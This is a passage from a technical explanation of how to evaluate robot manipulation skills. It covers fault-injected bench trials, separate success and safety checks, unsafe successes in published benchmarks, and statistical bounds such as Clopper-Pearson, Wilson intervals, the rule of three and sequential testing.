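The HexaShell results match the formula to within rounding. Without stored skills, slips occurred in 28.4% of trials, so the formula gives a success rate of $0.284 \times 0.28 + 0.716 \times 0.80$, or about 65%. In fact, 667 of 1,020 trials succeeded, also about 65%. With stored skills, the formula gives 84%, and the actual rate was 85%.

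By the formula, overall success would have risen from 65% to about 72% if the stored skills had only reduced the number of slips and left the success rates with and without a slip unchanged. The rest of the increase came from improvements in both of those rates.

In the bench test, the developer made 20% of the trials slip, so the overall pass rate is

$$0.80 \times 0.99 + 0.20 \times 0.84 = 0.96.$$

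If only 2% of real lifts slip, and the two conditional pass rates carry over to the real robot, the estimate becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.84 = 0.987.$$

At 1,000 lifts a day, a 98.7% success rate means about 13 failures instead of 40. The two calculations describe the same robot and differ only in the assumed frequency of slips.

Including so many slips in the test was still sensible, because at the real frequency of 2%, 500 trials would have contained only about ten slips, too few to learn much about them. Searches for rare failures also sample dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correct for this oversampling in the calculation.

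### Where the 2% comes from

The 2% figure has to come from real lifts on this bench or a very similar one, because in simulation the developer decides how often the part slips. Nguyen and colleagues report that real-world data on the consequences of robot failures are scarce. Their own measure assumes that a failure has happened and leaves out how often failures occur, so it cannot supply the figure.

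The developer needs to measure movement in the grip during every lift, including successful ones, because a part can slip and still end up in the right place. If real slips turned out like those in the bench test, this would happen in 84% of them. A log of only failed lifts would then record slips in about 0.3% of lifts instead of 2%.

The frequency of slips can also change after the developer measures it. In HexaShell, adding stored skills reduced the share of trials with a slip from 28% to 15%, so changing the bench skill could make an earlier estimate out of date. A new supplier, a different oil or worn finger pads could do the same.

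If slips affected 10% of lifts instead of 2%, overall success would fall from 98.7% to 97.5%, which the manager might hardly notice. But all the dangerous arm motion in the bench test occurred in slip trials, so if real slips were as dangerous as those in the test, such motion would become five times as common.

The 84% may also be wrong. Suppose slips affect 2% of real lifts, but the parts twist out of the grip as the hammer and wrench did, and only 28% of the lifts with slips succeed. Overall success would then be 97.6%. Running more trials with the original slip model would make the 84% more precise but would not reveal this error.

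The calculation also leaves out faults that the developer never tested. If 1% of real lifts involved such a fault and the other 99% succeeded at the estimated rate of 98.7%, overall success could range from 97.7%, if the skill failed every untested case, to 98.7%, if it handled them all.

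## How a trial is judged, and why a completed task can still be unsafe

The 84% pass rate in the bench's slip trials comes from a success check, a few lines of code that read the objects' positions in the simulator. The check could require the part to be within 3 cm of its target and no longer moving, with the gripper open.

The distance allowed between the block and its target can decide whether a trial passes. Joy counted a trial as a success if the block ended within 5 cm of the target. In the fault-free trials it ended 3.5 cm away, so all 20 passed. With a 3 cm limit, all 20 would have failed.

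A safety check covers the whole run, comparing a measurement with a limit at each time step. For contact force, the margin for the whole run is

$$\rho = \min_t\,(F_{\max} - F_t),$$

where $F_t$ is the force at time $t$ and $F_{\max}$ is the limit. A negative margin means that the arm broke the rule at least once. If the limit is 200 newtons and the force peaks at 260, the margin is −60 newtons, however short the peak.

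A full safety check for the bench would need at least these rules:

| Rule | What the check measures | When the run breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Force between the arm or part and anything it hits | The force exceeds the limit |
| Speed near people | Arm speed and distance to the nearest person | The arm moves too fast for that distance |
| Forbidden zone | Positions of the arm and the part | Either one enters the zone |
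| Dropped object | Whether anything supports the part | The part falls |
| Early release | Gripper opening and height of the part | The gripper opens before the part reaches the bench |

The bench developer's check covers only the arm's motion, so it includes the rules on speed and forbidden zones but not the other three.

### The four outcomes

With two separate verdicts, each trial has one of four outcomes. The bench trials divide up like this:

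| Trials | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 396 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Injected slip | 82 | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| All | 478 | 2 | 19 | 1 |

The pass rate counts the first two columns together.

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured all four outcomes for four policies. They built 66 scenarios in RoboTwin by adding hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps to existing tasks. Their rules cover five of the benchmark's 13 hazard categories: force, heat, distance from obstacles, distance between the robot's two arms, and the order of steps. The other eight categories add misleading instructions or poor visibility to the same scenarios.

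| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 12.5% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 25.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 29.4% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 37.5% |

ACT had twice as many unsafe successes as OpenVLA-OFT. Because it succeeded less often, the unsafe share of its successes was three times as high. The weaker policies also often broke safety rules when they failed. ACT did so in 54% of its failures, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-OFT.

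Lyu and colleagues also record near misses. They count a negative margin $q$ as a violation and a margin between 0 and a threshold $\epsilon$ as a warning. They add up the time spent below $\epsilon$, along with a penalty that grows as the margin shrinks. In one run, a robot successfully lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time in a warning or violation zone. It was too close to a heat source for about 40% of the run but never crossed the heat limit, so a check that recorded only violations would have missed that exposure.

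### A stop that protects people lowers the pass rate

Suppose the bench developer changes the skill so that the arm stops whenever it detects a slip. If every stop works and none causes a new hazard, all 100 slip trials become safe failures. The three dangerous motions disappear, but the pass rate falls from 96% to 79.2% because only the 396 passes in trials without a fault remain.

If 2% of real lifts slip, the estimated success rate falls from 98.7% to 97.0%. At 1,000 lifts a day, about 30 fail instead of 13, and someone has to clear 20 stopped lifts. The production manager may reasonably object to the extra failures and work, but a developer who compared only pass rates would choose the version that sometimes swings dangerously.

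The same thing happened in Joy's trials, where the program rejected all 15 of Llama-3's corrupted plans before the arm moved, and each trial counted as a failure. Tian and colleagues use a separate label, "defended", for runs in which the robot meets a hazard and safely stops, refuses, avoids it or recovers. Stopping does not always qualify, because an arm that freezes with a loose part above someone's hand leaves that person at risk.

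### EAST: four questions about every run

EAST, the testing system that Tian and colleagues developed, uses eight kinds of fault. They first tried each one in 200 runs:

| Fault | What it changes | Runs that met the challenge | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked target | Hides the target in the camera image | 150 | 85 |
| Missing target | Removes the target from the instruction | 166 | 67 |
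| Swapped roles | Exchanges objects or arms in the instruction | 166 | 67 |
| Moved object | Changes an object's position or angle | 116 | 68 |
| Changed friction | Makes an object more or less slippery | 166 | 68 |
| Gripper override | Replaces a command to the gripper | 103 | 76 |
| Delayed arm | Holds back one arm's commands | 163 | 68 |
| Mistimed handover | Makes one arm let go before the other is ready | 200 | 200 |

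The six RoboTwin tasks were handing over a block, hitting a block with a hammer, putting a container on a plate, placing a burger and fries, opening a microwave and adjusting a bottle. ACT and RDT each attempted all six. ACT takes no written instruction, so the two instruction faults apply only to RDT. The handover fault applies only to the handover task. These restrictions leave 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault.

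For each run, Tian and colleagues ask whether the fault took effect, whether the policy met the situation the fault was meant to create, whether the run broke a safety rule, and whether the robot completed the task. A fault can take effect without the policy meeting that situation. For example, a change to the handover timing may take effect in the program, but it tests nothing if the run ends before the handover. If the records don't show that the fault occurred, Tian and colleagues mark the test as invalid.

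They calculate three rates from the answers:

$$\text{valid-test yield} = \frac{N_V}{N_M - N_I},\qquad \text{exposure rate} = \frac{N_W}{N_V},\qquad \text{safety-failure rate} = \frac{N_F}{N_V}.$$

Here $N_M$ is the number of attempts to generate a test, $N_I$ the number lost to computer failures, $N_V$ the number of valid tests, $N_W$ the number in which the policy met the challenge, and $N_F$ the number of safety failures.

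In the main experiment, each method of choosing tests was allowed 600 tests, divided equally among the tasks, the policies and five repetitions. Random-Legal chose randomly from the permitted faults and settings, while Rule-Based always chose the first fault that applied.

| Method | Valid tests | Met the challenge | Broke a safety rule | Broke a rule and completed the task | Combinations with valid evidence, per repetition |
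|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 392 (76.1%) | 182 (35.3%) | 82 (15.9%) | 63 of 74 |
| Random-Legal | 546 | 408 (74.7%) | 197 (36.1%) | 93 (17.0%) | 53 to 59 of 74 |
| Rule-Based | 600 | 443 (73.8%) | 248 (41.3%) | 106 (17.7%) | 12 of 74 |

Of the 182 EAST runs that broke a safety rule, 82 (45%) also completed the task, so a success check alone would have passed them. Those 82 runs are 15.9% of all 515 valid runs, including those that failed the task. This figure is not comparable with those of Lyu and colleagues, who report the percentage of successful runs that were unsafe. It also does not estimate how often a robot would break a rule in ordinary use, because every run was meant to include a fault.

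EAST's advantage was broader coverage, as it generated tests for all 74 combinations in every repetition and obtained valid evidence for 63 of them each time. But it did not find more failures than random selection, and it exposed only 27 distinct patterns of unsafe behaviour, while random selection exposed 39.

Another 600 runs with no fault produced no safety failures, but this is weak evidence that ordinary operation is safe. Tian and colleagues count a safety failure only when the policy has encountered the intended challenge, and these runs contained no such challenge.

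To test reproducibility, they repeated all 1,600 runs from the first experiment with the same settings and seeds, and every repeat showed the same safety-relevant behaviour. They also chose eight varied cases from the main experiment and reran each once with all its original seeds and ten times with a new policy seed, and all 88 replays matched the originals. By comparison, about 7% of the RoboTwin verdicts that Zhou and colleagues compared changed between runs. However, eight cases chosen for variety cannot show how often the main experiment's other results would repeat.

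One of the eight was an unsafe success. Tian and colleagues changed RDT's instruction from putting the container on the plate to putting the plate on the container. The robot still put the container on the plate, which met the original success check. The run counted as unsafe because of an earlier release, when the container was more than 5 cm horizontally or 3 cm vertically from the plate's centre. This release is at position 1 in the log and task completion is at position 121, so the robot may not have picked up the container before the release. Even if it had, setting a container down slightly off target on an empty table is hardly dangerous. The 82 unsafe successes therefore broke Tian and colleagues' rules, but how dangerous they were depends on what those rules prohibit.

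### Unsafe successes in ordinary benchmark runs

Successful trials can be unsafe even when no fault is injected. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds eight safety rules to existing benchmarks without changing their tasks or success checks. Three rules limit contact force to 200 newtons, one for the arm against furniture, one for a held object against furniture, and one for any contact. The other five forbid moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, letting an object slip 2 cm in the gripper, exceeding 87 newton-metres of torque at a joint, and letting the arm touch itself.

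They tested 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one rule. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, 81.9%, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

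A robot that never moved would break none of these rules, so Fan and colleagues checked for safe failures in which the robot touched nothing. They found none in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task set, and the highest share was 7.2%. Inaction therefore does not explain the safety scores.

They also score how badly a run broke a rule:

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{\Delta}\right),$$

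where $\Delta$ is the distance from the limit to a level they treat as severe. For contact force, $\Delta$ is 200 newtons, so a peak of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and anything from 400 upwards scores 1. The policy $\pi_0$ had the fewest unsafe successes in the kitchens, at 12.3% of runs, but the worst average severity. A count of violations alone would have made it look better than it was.

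None of these scenes contains a person, so Fan and colleagues did not test the rule that matters most on the bench, the one about speed near people.

### Hazards that force and distance rules miss

A robot can also do harm while moving gently and accurately. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of scenes that require almost the same movement, which is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a stove in the unsafe one. They created 51 risk scenarios, used ten pairs for their main tests, and trained four policies only on the safe versions.

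The policies learned the movement and also used it in the hazardous versions of the tasks. In simulation, $\pi_0$ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones. On a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction, it completed 46.0% and 39.6%, respectively. When the task was a handover to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it completed the hazardous version 82% of the time. After further training on examples of refusal, it completed only 0.4% of the hazardous tasks on the real arm but still completed 47.4% of the safe ones.

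Chen and colleagues also record how far each run got. A run reaches "attempt" when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object, and "commit" when the arm or object reaches a position where the hazard is about to occur. When told to insert an object into a power outlet, a policy called NORA succeeded in 34% of runs and another, VLA-Adapter, in 36%. But NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of runs and VLA-Adapter in 46%. NORA's slightly lower success rate came from clumsiness, so it isn't evidence that NORA is safer.

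### Missing rules and badly set limits

A safety check can detect only breaches of written rules. Tian and colleagues based their fault categories on 15 papers, so a hazard that none of those papers reported could easily be missing. For the bench, the developer wrote no rule about dropped parts, so the 15 slip trials that count as safe failures may include some in which a 1 kg metal part fell where a worker's hand would be.

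A rule can also have no effect because its limit is too high. Joy's collision limit is 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Joy chose it because ordinary grasps in the simulator produced brief forces of 2,000 to 2,600 newtons, which a lower limit might have flagged as collisions. These forces probably come from how the simulator calculates contact, since a gripper like the one on the bench presses with about 30 newtons. But the monitor ignored forces between the gripper and the object it was holding, so the limit did not need to allow for them. An arm could have hit another object ten times as hard as Fan and colleagues allow without triggering the alarm.

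Their own 200-newton limit is debatable too. They borrowed it from a technical specification for robots that work beside people and applied it mostly to contact with furniture. They then scored the same runs again with other limits:

| Force limit | LIBERO runs that broke no rule | Unsafe share of LIBERO successes | Kitchen runs that broke no rule | Unsafe share of kitchen successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
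| 100 newtons | 60.9% | 37.2% | 26.3% | 71.1% |
| 200 newtons | 78.1% | 19.6% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| 500 newtons | 87.0% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 25.5% |

The ranking of policies changed less than the percentages, though at 500 newtons a different policy was safest in all five task sets. Many of the violations were very short. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above 200 newtons for at least two control steps, or a tenth of a second, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared. They warn that the simulator smooths brief impacts, so the size of these peaks depends partly on the software.

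Some results suggest that a rule does not suit its task. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule. Either the task is difficult to do safely or the rule forbids contact that the task requires. By contrast, none of the 22,500 runs exceeded the torque limit, which could mean that the robots were gentle or that the limit was too loose.

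Explicit rules let other people find and correct such mistakes. Joy stated the 3,000-newton limit and the reason for it, so a reader can see what is wrong with it. Fan and colleagues require every limit to come from an outside reference, such as a standard or a hardware rating, and never from the behaviour of the policies under test. Because they had kept the recordings, they could also try new limits without running the robots again.

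The alternative is to use a model to identify what is dangerous, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to flag hazardous tasks. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a valuable object. It also wrongly flagged a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. A written list of objects that must not go in the bin would be incomplete, but anyone could read it and add to it.

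Bad limits are easier to find by inspection than missing rules, because a reader has to think of a hazard before noticing that no rule covers it. The bench developer can at least add the rule about dropped parts, set its limit before looking at the results, and apply it to the 500 recorded trials. If the arm dropped the part in 10 of the 15 slip trials now counted as safe failures, the bench totals would change from 19 safe failures and 1 unsafe failure to 9 safe and 11 unsafe, and the pass rate would still be 96%.

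## What a count of passes and failures proves

Whatever rules the developer writes, the checks produce a count of passes. The bench trials gave 480 passes from 500 seeds, but another 500 seeds from the same generator might have given 474 or 487. The binomial model, which describes repeated coin tosses, shows how much such counts vary by chance and therefore how much one count can prove.

### From coin tosses to trials

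Suppose a bent coin lands heads with probability $p$. Two heads in three tosses can come in three orders, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$, so the chance of exactly two heads is $3p^2(1-p)$. For $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the same reasoning gives

$$P(K=k) = \binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of possible orders. For a robot skill, a pass takes the place of heads, and $p$ is the unknown success rate.

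The model has three assumptions. The trials must be independent, so that one result does not make another more or less likely. The skill must stay the same throughout, so the developer cannot repair the policy partway through the trials, though the policy may sample its motions at random. Every trial's scene and faults must come from the same distribution.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) is an early source for this approach in robot learning. Its example of a broken assumption is a sunset during testing, which puts the later trials in different light. The paper advises writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before running any of them.

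### Exact bounds and Wilson intervals

NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* (2026) asks whether a policy that succeeds nine times out of ten is really a 90% policy or a weaker one that got lucky. By the binomial formula, a skill with a true success rate of 80% would pass at least nine of ten trials 38% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out 80%. A 60% skill would do so slightly less than 5% of the time. The chance reaches 5% at a true rate of 60.6%, so a test with a 5% cutoff would rule out only rates below that.

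That line is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. In general, for $k$ passes in $n$ trials, it is the success rate $p_L$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

The bound exceeds the true success rate only when the skill passes unusually often by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call the bound exact because this limit holds for any number of trials and any true success rate. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

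The Wilson interval approximates the spread of the counts with a bell curve. With $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends it over the simplest textbook interval, which shrinks to zero width when every trial passes. The two methods give these results for five counts:

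| Passes | Pass rate | Exact lower bound, one-sided | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60.6% | 55.5% to 99.7% | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| 8 of 15 | 53% | 30.0% | 26.6% to 78.7% | 30.1% to 75.2% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 81.9% | 78.2% to 100% | 79.6% to 100% |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 82.0% | 80.5% to 95.9% | 80.8% to 95.1% |
| 480 of 500 | 96% | 94.2% | 93.9% to 97.5% | 93.9% to 97.4% |

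Passing 15 out of 15 trials supports almost the same lower bound on the true success rate as passing 63 out of 70. Sun and colleagues require only 8 passes out of 15 to admit a hint to Skeptic's library, and with that result the true success rate could still be 30%. NVIDIA calculates that estimating a success rate of around 90% to within about two percentage points takes 1,030 trials.

The Wilson interval works well for reporting results because it is usually narrower than the exact interval and its error rate is close to 5% on average. For some true success rates, though, its error rate goes above 5%. The exact bound's error rate never goes above the stated rate, which makes the bound suitable for deciding whether a skill meets a limit, especially when failures are rare.

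### What 480 out of 500 describes

The lower bound of 94.2% applies only to the mixture of trials in the test, a fifth of which included a slip. Calculated separately, the lower bound is 97.7% for trials without a fault (396 of 400 succeeded) and 76.7% for trials with a slip (84 of 100). If the production manager knew that 2% of real lifts slip, and the simulated success rates carried over to real lifts, the overall lower bound would be 97.0%. If every lift slipped, it would be 76.7%.

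Pooling different tasks causes the same problem. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools results across a benchmark's tasks and acknowledges that this treats their outcomes as interchangeable. The pooled figure is a fair average for those tasks but gives little information about performance on the worst one.

### Ten trials per task

Tests with very few trials per task are still common. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* covers 113 papers on methods, 89 of which include tests on a real robot. Nineteen of those 89 do not report the number of trials. Among the 39 that report trials per task or condition, the most common number is ten and the median is 15. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 trials.

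Simulated tests can be just as small. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises five times per task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. If the runs are independent, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 61 and 43, but it could easily produce the one between 43 and 41. Astra also passed all ten runs on each of three tasks (the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor). The exact lower bound on its true success rate for each of these tasks is 74%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 72% to 100% for ten passes in ten trials.

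The uncertainty is just as large when every trial fails. No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, but after ten failures in ten trials, a model's true success rate could still be as high as 26%. The test therefore shows that none of the models is reliable at this task, but not that any of them is incapable of it.

Ten runs per task are reasonable for finding which abilities a robot lacks altogether. But even if all ten passed, they could not support a claim that the robot fails less than 1% of the time.

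### When nothing fails

With no failures, the exact bound becomes simple enough to work out by hand. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all pass is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Engineers often call this the rule of three. One failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

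| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | 29 | 46 |
| Less than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Less than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Less than one in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million |

At 1,000 lifts a day, a physical test bench would have to run for more than eight years without a failure to support the last claim. A simulator can run the same three million trials much sooner, but the bound would apply to the simulated robot. Vincent and colleagues stress that their bounds are valid only for the environment in which the trials took place.

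The rule works for any event that a check can count. On the bench, the safety check found no dangerous arm motion in the 400 trials without a fault, which gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the rate of such motions. If 980 of the day's 1,000 lifts involve no slip, there could still be about seven dangerous motions a day among them.

With a one-sided 95% Wilson bound, 268 trials without a failure would be enough to claim a failure rate below 1%. But a skill that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass all 268 trials 6.8% of the time, so the claim would be wrong more often than the 5% that the confidence level allows. The exact method requires 299 trials and keeps the error rate within 5%.

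### What a prior adds

If the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence, the 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 1%. A Bayesian calculation does give that probability, but it needs a prior, which is a starting belief about the failure rate.

The usual choice is a Beta distribution with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $f$ failures and $s$ passes, the updated belief is

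$$p \sim \text{Beta}(a+f,\ b+s).$$

Each failure adds one to the first parameter and each pass adds one to the second, so the prior acts like a set of trials already counted. *Memory Without Curation* uses Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any trials are run. This choice of prior has little effect on the bounds. For 15 passes out of 15, there is a 95% probability that the success rate is above 82.9%, compared with an exact bound of 81.9%. For 480 out of 500, the two bounds agree to a tenth of a percentage point.

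A stronger prior can influence the result more than the trials do. Suppose the bench developer believes from experience that such skills fail about once in 1,000 lifts and chooses Beta(1, 999). Before any trial, this prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.30%. After 299 trials without a failure, that 95% limit falls to 0.23%. If five of the 299 trials had failed, the observed failure rate would be 1.7%, but the mean of the updated distribution would be only 0.46%.

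Such a prior is reasonable if it comes from thousands of real lifts by a nearly identical skill, but if it comes from the developer's optimism, the result will mostly reflect that optimism. The developer should state where the prior came from and also report the result under a Beta(1, 1) prior, so that the safety officer can see how much of the claim depends on the new trials.

### Bounds used as a pass mark

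Vincent and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of passes before calculating their bound. This makes it slightly tighter than the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is more conservative than necessary. Two testers with the same count will therefore usually get slightly different bounds, which is awkward for a certificate unless someone draws the random number once and records it.

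The method was tested on five simulated tasks after the colours of objects or surroundings were changed. For each task, 100 bounds were calculated, each from 40 runs, and compared with the success rate over 1,000 runs. Depending on the task, 90% to 97% of the bounds were correct, against a target of 95%.

One test used a real robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, and the lower bound on its success rate was 3.5%. When the other objects in view were not red, it succeeded in 38 of 50, and the bound was 64.1%. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for 38 of 50 is 64.0%, so the refinement made almost no difference there. A user who required 60% success could accept the robot in the second setting but not the first. Neither bound applies to a kitchen with both kinds of object unless someone knows how often each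 setting occurs.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, turned the bound into an acceptance test for policies whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect. They count an episode as a failure if the policy does not complete the task or if it exceeds a safety limit. They calculate the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate, and the policy passes only if the bound is 5% or less. They ran four policies in each of three simulated environments, with 10,000 episodes for each policy and setting. Only two of the 12 combinations passed without added disturbances. The results for four of them show why:

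| Robot and training method | Failed the task | Exceeded the safety limit | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO with a safety limit | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
| Point, TRPO with a safety limit | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Car, TRPO with a safety limit | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |

TRPO is a standard trial-and-error training method. The first policy would have looked excellent if judged only on task completion. Counting either kind of failure solves that problem, but the combined count doesn't show which kind occurred, so a buyer also needs a separate column for each.

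The results depend heavily on what counts as unsafe. GS and colleagues add up a cost for unsafe behaviour during each episode and count a violation only if the total exceeds 100. With small deliberate disturbances to the ant's sensors and motors, the upper bound on the violation rate averaged 3.2% over nine settings. Lowering the limit to 25, the value used in training, raised the average bound to 79.5%.

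The bench skill, with 20 failures in 500 trials, would narrowly fail this test. *CORE-RL* uses 90% confidence, and at that level a skill with 20 failures passes only if it has run at least 538 trials. With 500 trials, the upper bound on the bench skill's failure rate is 5.4%.

### Repeats and near-copies

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but a simulator makes it easy to run many trials that are almost the same. Suppose 300 trials without a failure consist of 30 scenes run ten times each, and every repeat of a scene gives the same result. The developer then has only 30 independent results, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

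Repeats usually agree only partly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same scene and each scene runs $m$ times, then $n$ trials give about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the 500 bench trials had come from 50 scenes run ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth about 91 independent trials. The lower bound on the success rate would fall from 94% to about 91%.

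The simplest remedy is to use a new scene for every trial. Where repeats are useful, the unit of analysis should be the scene, not the individual run. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) ran each of LIBERO's 2,000 starting scenes three times, averaged the three results, and calculated its intervals by resampling whole scenes. Resampling whole tasks instead, to allow for similarities between scenes within a task, widened the interval for the paper's main improvement from 0.12–0.82 percentage points to 0.07–0.98.

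*LIBERO-RIG* (2026) also draws whole tasks, because each of its conditions has 500 runs but only ten tasks. It warns that intervals based on ten groups may be wrong more than 5% of the time. Redrawing doesn't help when nothing has failed, because every new draw will also contain no failures. The developer can then use the rule of three, counting scenes instead of trials.

The unit to count also depends on the claim. To say that the bench arm can handle parts it has never seen, the developer must count distinct parts, not trials, because running one familiar part 500 times would not show how the arm does on new ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that estimating the success rate on new objects to within ten percentage points takes 93 objects.

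### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas for a single count also assume that the developer chose the number of trials without looking at the results. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding trials only while a pass seems possible from the early results. But a developer who keeps checking the ordinary bound and stops as soon as it meets the requirement gives a bad policy several chances to pass by luck.

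At 90% confidence, a policy meets the 5% limit on its failure rate with no failures in 45 episodes, one in 77, two in 105 or three in 132. If the developer checks at all four points and stops at the first pass, a policy whose true failure rate is just over 5% would pass about 20% of the time, twice the 10% error rate that 90% confidence allows. Further checks would raise the chance of a wrong pass.

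*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem when researchers compare two policies, find no clear winner and add more trials. It proposes a sequential test, which applies a stricter requirement each time researchers check the results, so that the total error stays within a limit they set in advance. They also set a maximum number of trials in advance, but can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

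For the bench, a few planned looks would be enough. The developer could check after every 100 trials and allow a 1% chance of error at each of the five looks, which adds up to 5%. If 480 of the 500 trials passed, the final lower bound would be 93.5%, slightly below the 94.2% for a single look.

A developer who wants to look after every trial needs a confidence sequence. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) defines this as a series of intervals that all contain the true value, at every sample size at once, with the stated probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version:

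$$\hat p_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total allowance for error, and $\delta_n$ is the share used after trial $n$. The shares add up to $\delta$ however long the test continues. Leaving the length open loosens the bound. With $\delta = 0.05$, 480 passes out of 500 give a lower bound of only 83% on the success rate. Better formulas give narrower intervals, but for a test that takes an afternoon in simulation, fixing the number of trials in advance is easier.

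### Testing several versions and reporting the best

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a skill, all of which fail slightly too often to be acceptable. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%, and the developer will want to report that version.

When several versions of a policy are tested and only the best result is reported, that score is also likely to be too high. *SuperSuit* (2026), which trained robots to move and handle objects, tested three saved stages of each policy in 20 real trials per task and reported the best. It states that this biases the results upward and that its intervals do not account for the selection. The bias can be large. If three versions all had a true success rate of 80%, the highest of their scores over 20 trials would average 87%.

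A developer can choose the best version on one set of seeds, then test only that version on a fresh set and calculate the bound from the fresh results alone. If every version needs its own claim, the developer can divide the allowed 5% chance of error among them. With ten versions, each gets 0.5%, and the number of failure-free trials each needs to show a failure rate below 1% rises from 299 to 528.

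*CORE-RL* makes this correction because it tests each policy in nine settings, and the correction changed one of the verdicts above. The car policy failed in 4.6% of episodes. At 90% confidence for that setting alone, the upper bound would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. The correction raised the bound to 5.1%, so the policy did not pass.

Dividing the allowance equally becomes wasteful when there are many comparisons. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies by passing the allowance from each settled comparison to those still open, and directs new trials to policies that are hard to separate. It needed up to 50% fewer real-robot trials than other methods with the same guarantee. Early simulation results can guide how it divides the allowance. If the simulation is misleading, more trials are needed, but the guarantee still holds.

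### Tuning on the test seeds

Dividing the allowance among versions works if the developer created them without seeing the test results, but not if the developer based each new version on the last score, because the versions then depend on the seeds.

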